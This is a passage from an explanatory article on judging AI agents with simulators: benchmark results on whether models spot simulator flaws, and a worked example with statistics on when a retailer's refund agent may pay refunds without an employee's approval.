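| GPT-6 Astra | 80 | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69 | 81 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 | 34 | 30 |
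| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Always following the simulator | 87 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved more than half of the pairs. Most of the other models trusted the simulator too much.

The 13 models identified the flaw in 1,238 answers but still chose the wrong design in about a quarter of them. Among these wrong choices, the models kept a bad recommendation in 190 and gave up a good one in 102. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were of the second kind, in which it found a real flaw and then rejected a recommendation that the flaw did not affect.

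Telling a model to look for flaws can just make it more suspicious. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the description of the system, it found the flaw much more often. It correctly rejected 25 more of the bad recommendations but misjudged 16 more of the good ones. A more specific instruction looked better in a small side experiment. It asked the models to consider whether the flaw affects all candidates equally and whether it is enough to overturn the leader's advantage. The models solved 74 of 120 pairs, up from 61, though some of that gain could be chance.

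The test covers only one type of system, and its right answers come from another simulator. The flaws were also visible in code the models could read. A simulated customer has no such code, so a model would find it harder to work out how the customer's excessive politeness affects a refund agent. The retailer could use a strong model to list a simulator's possible flaws and predict which agents each one favours, but the retailer should check the important flaws with real trials.

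### The same simulator at two levels of stakes

Suppose the retailer has a simulated shop whose customers are more polite than real ones. It faces two decisions. The numbers are again invented.

| | Choosing a draft for a trial | Letting the agent pay on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two wordings of the agent's instructions handles more requests correctly? | Will fewer than one in 1,000 conversations end in a wrongful refund? |
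| What else informs the decision | A one-week live trial, in which an employee approves every refund | 100 real conversations with no wrongful refund |
| Cost of a wrong decision | A wasted week | Up to 1,500 wrongful refunds a month |
| What the simulator must get right | Which draft is better | A very low failure rate |
| Is the simulator adequate? | Yes | No |

For the first decision, the retailer looks at 12 earlier wording changes that it tested both in simulation and with real customers. The simulator correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 10 of them. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 52% to 98%, and 12 changes are far too few to justify shipping new ones without a live trial. But a wrong choice here loses only a week, and the live trial will probably reveal a bad draft. The excess politeness should also affect both drafts about equally, unless one is meant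 to make the agent firmer with pushy customers. In that case, the retailer should put both drafts in the trial.

For the second decision, the simulator shows ten wrongful refunds in 20,000 conversations. That rate of 0.05% is half the permitted rate, but the simulated customers are polite, and polite customers rarely push an agent into breaking a rule. The earlier changes don't help either, because none of them let the agent pay without approval. None of the 100 real conversations failed, so using them to correct the simulated rate would not help, and they are consistent with a real rate of up to 3%. With 50,000 conversations a month and an average wrongful refund of 80 dollars, the loss could reach 120,000 dollars a month.

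The missing evidence is fairly easy to get. The retailer needs about 3,000 real conversations without a wrongful refund to show, with 95% confidence, that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It handles that many in about two days. If employees review each refund before it is paid during that time, they can stop the wrongful ones and still count them as failures. With one failure, the retailer would need about 4,750 conversations in total.

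If the retailer can't spare the employees, it can let the agent pay refunds on its own in only 5% of conversations. Even at a failure rate of 3%, this would limit the loss in the first month to about 6,000 dollars. Employees could check those refunds afterwards, and the retailer would get 2,500 of the real conversations it needs that month.

After the full release, the retailer should keep checking a random sample of refunds. An employee who checks 300 random refunds a month and finds none wrongful can conclude that at most about 1% of refunds are wrongful. If a tenth of all conversations end in a refund, that is at most about one wrongful refund per 1,000 conversations, which is the limit the retailer set.
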